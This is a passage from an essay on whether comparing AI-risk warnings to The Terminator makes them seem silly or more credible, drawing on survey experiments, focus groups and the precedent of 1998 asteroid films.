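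skluug thinks people who warn about AI should accept the comparison with *The Terminator*. Someone who denies it and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave an audience wondering whether it has misunderstood or is being misled. The post also mentions asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) with helping to win support for watching the skies, and Kirby says their scientific advisers wanted people to stop laughing at the subject.

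This is the best precedent for using films to warn about AI, but the films may have worked largely because a real impact had happened first. Ord says that people were already thinking about impacts because they had seen news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter, and he isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

### When a real warning sounds like a film

Critics of the *Terminator* comparison disagree about the harm it does. Reason (2024) says the films may damage public perceptions of AI, and quotes Altman's complaint that every early article about OpenAI "used the same Terminator photo". On this view, the image makes AI too frightening. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by skluug, thinks the image has damaged work on AI risk by making the danger look ridiculous. Both views could be right about different people, but they would call for different responses to a warning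 that sounds like a film.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly testing whether film villains make warnings about AI look silly. Its experiment, run on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, used pictures of Skynet and Ultron and a one-sentence warning that AI might disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". The group that saw both the pictures and the warning supported AI least, averaging 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.70 in the most favourable group. If the pictures had made the warning look silly, this group should have been less affected by it.

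This counts against Piper's view, but not decisively. The combination of text and picture accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in support. Bingaman and colleagues also measured support for AI rather than belief in the warning, and a picture of a Terminator might reduce support without making a catastrophe seem more likely.

The survey experiment on autonomous weapons had more mixed results. Good Authority reports that Kevin Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 respondents about the weapons and about which science fiction films they had seen, with half getting the film question first. Reminding people of the films made no significant difference overall. But among the keenest viewers, those who had been reminded opposed the weapons more strongly, so the resemblance to fiction evidently didn't make the danger seem less serious to them.

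A few of the Budapest students showed a boomerang effect, the reaction Piper fears. After hearing about the hack, the Engagious groups instead brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and found the danger more plausible than the earlier groups had. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people turn to fiction because AI has few real precedents. But a real precedent led the Engagious groups to mention more films, though the script had invited the comparison by calling the danger science fiction.

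Engagious changed the evidence and admitted the resemblance in the same script, so its tests can't show whether the admission helped. An experiment could give all participants the same account of the Hugging Face hack, add a comparison with *The Terminator* for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone whether they believe the account and whether they expect something worse. Nobody seems to have done this, and campaigners are largely guessing when they decide whether to mention Skynet.
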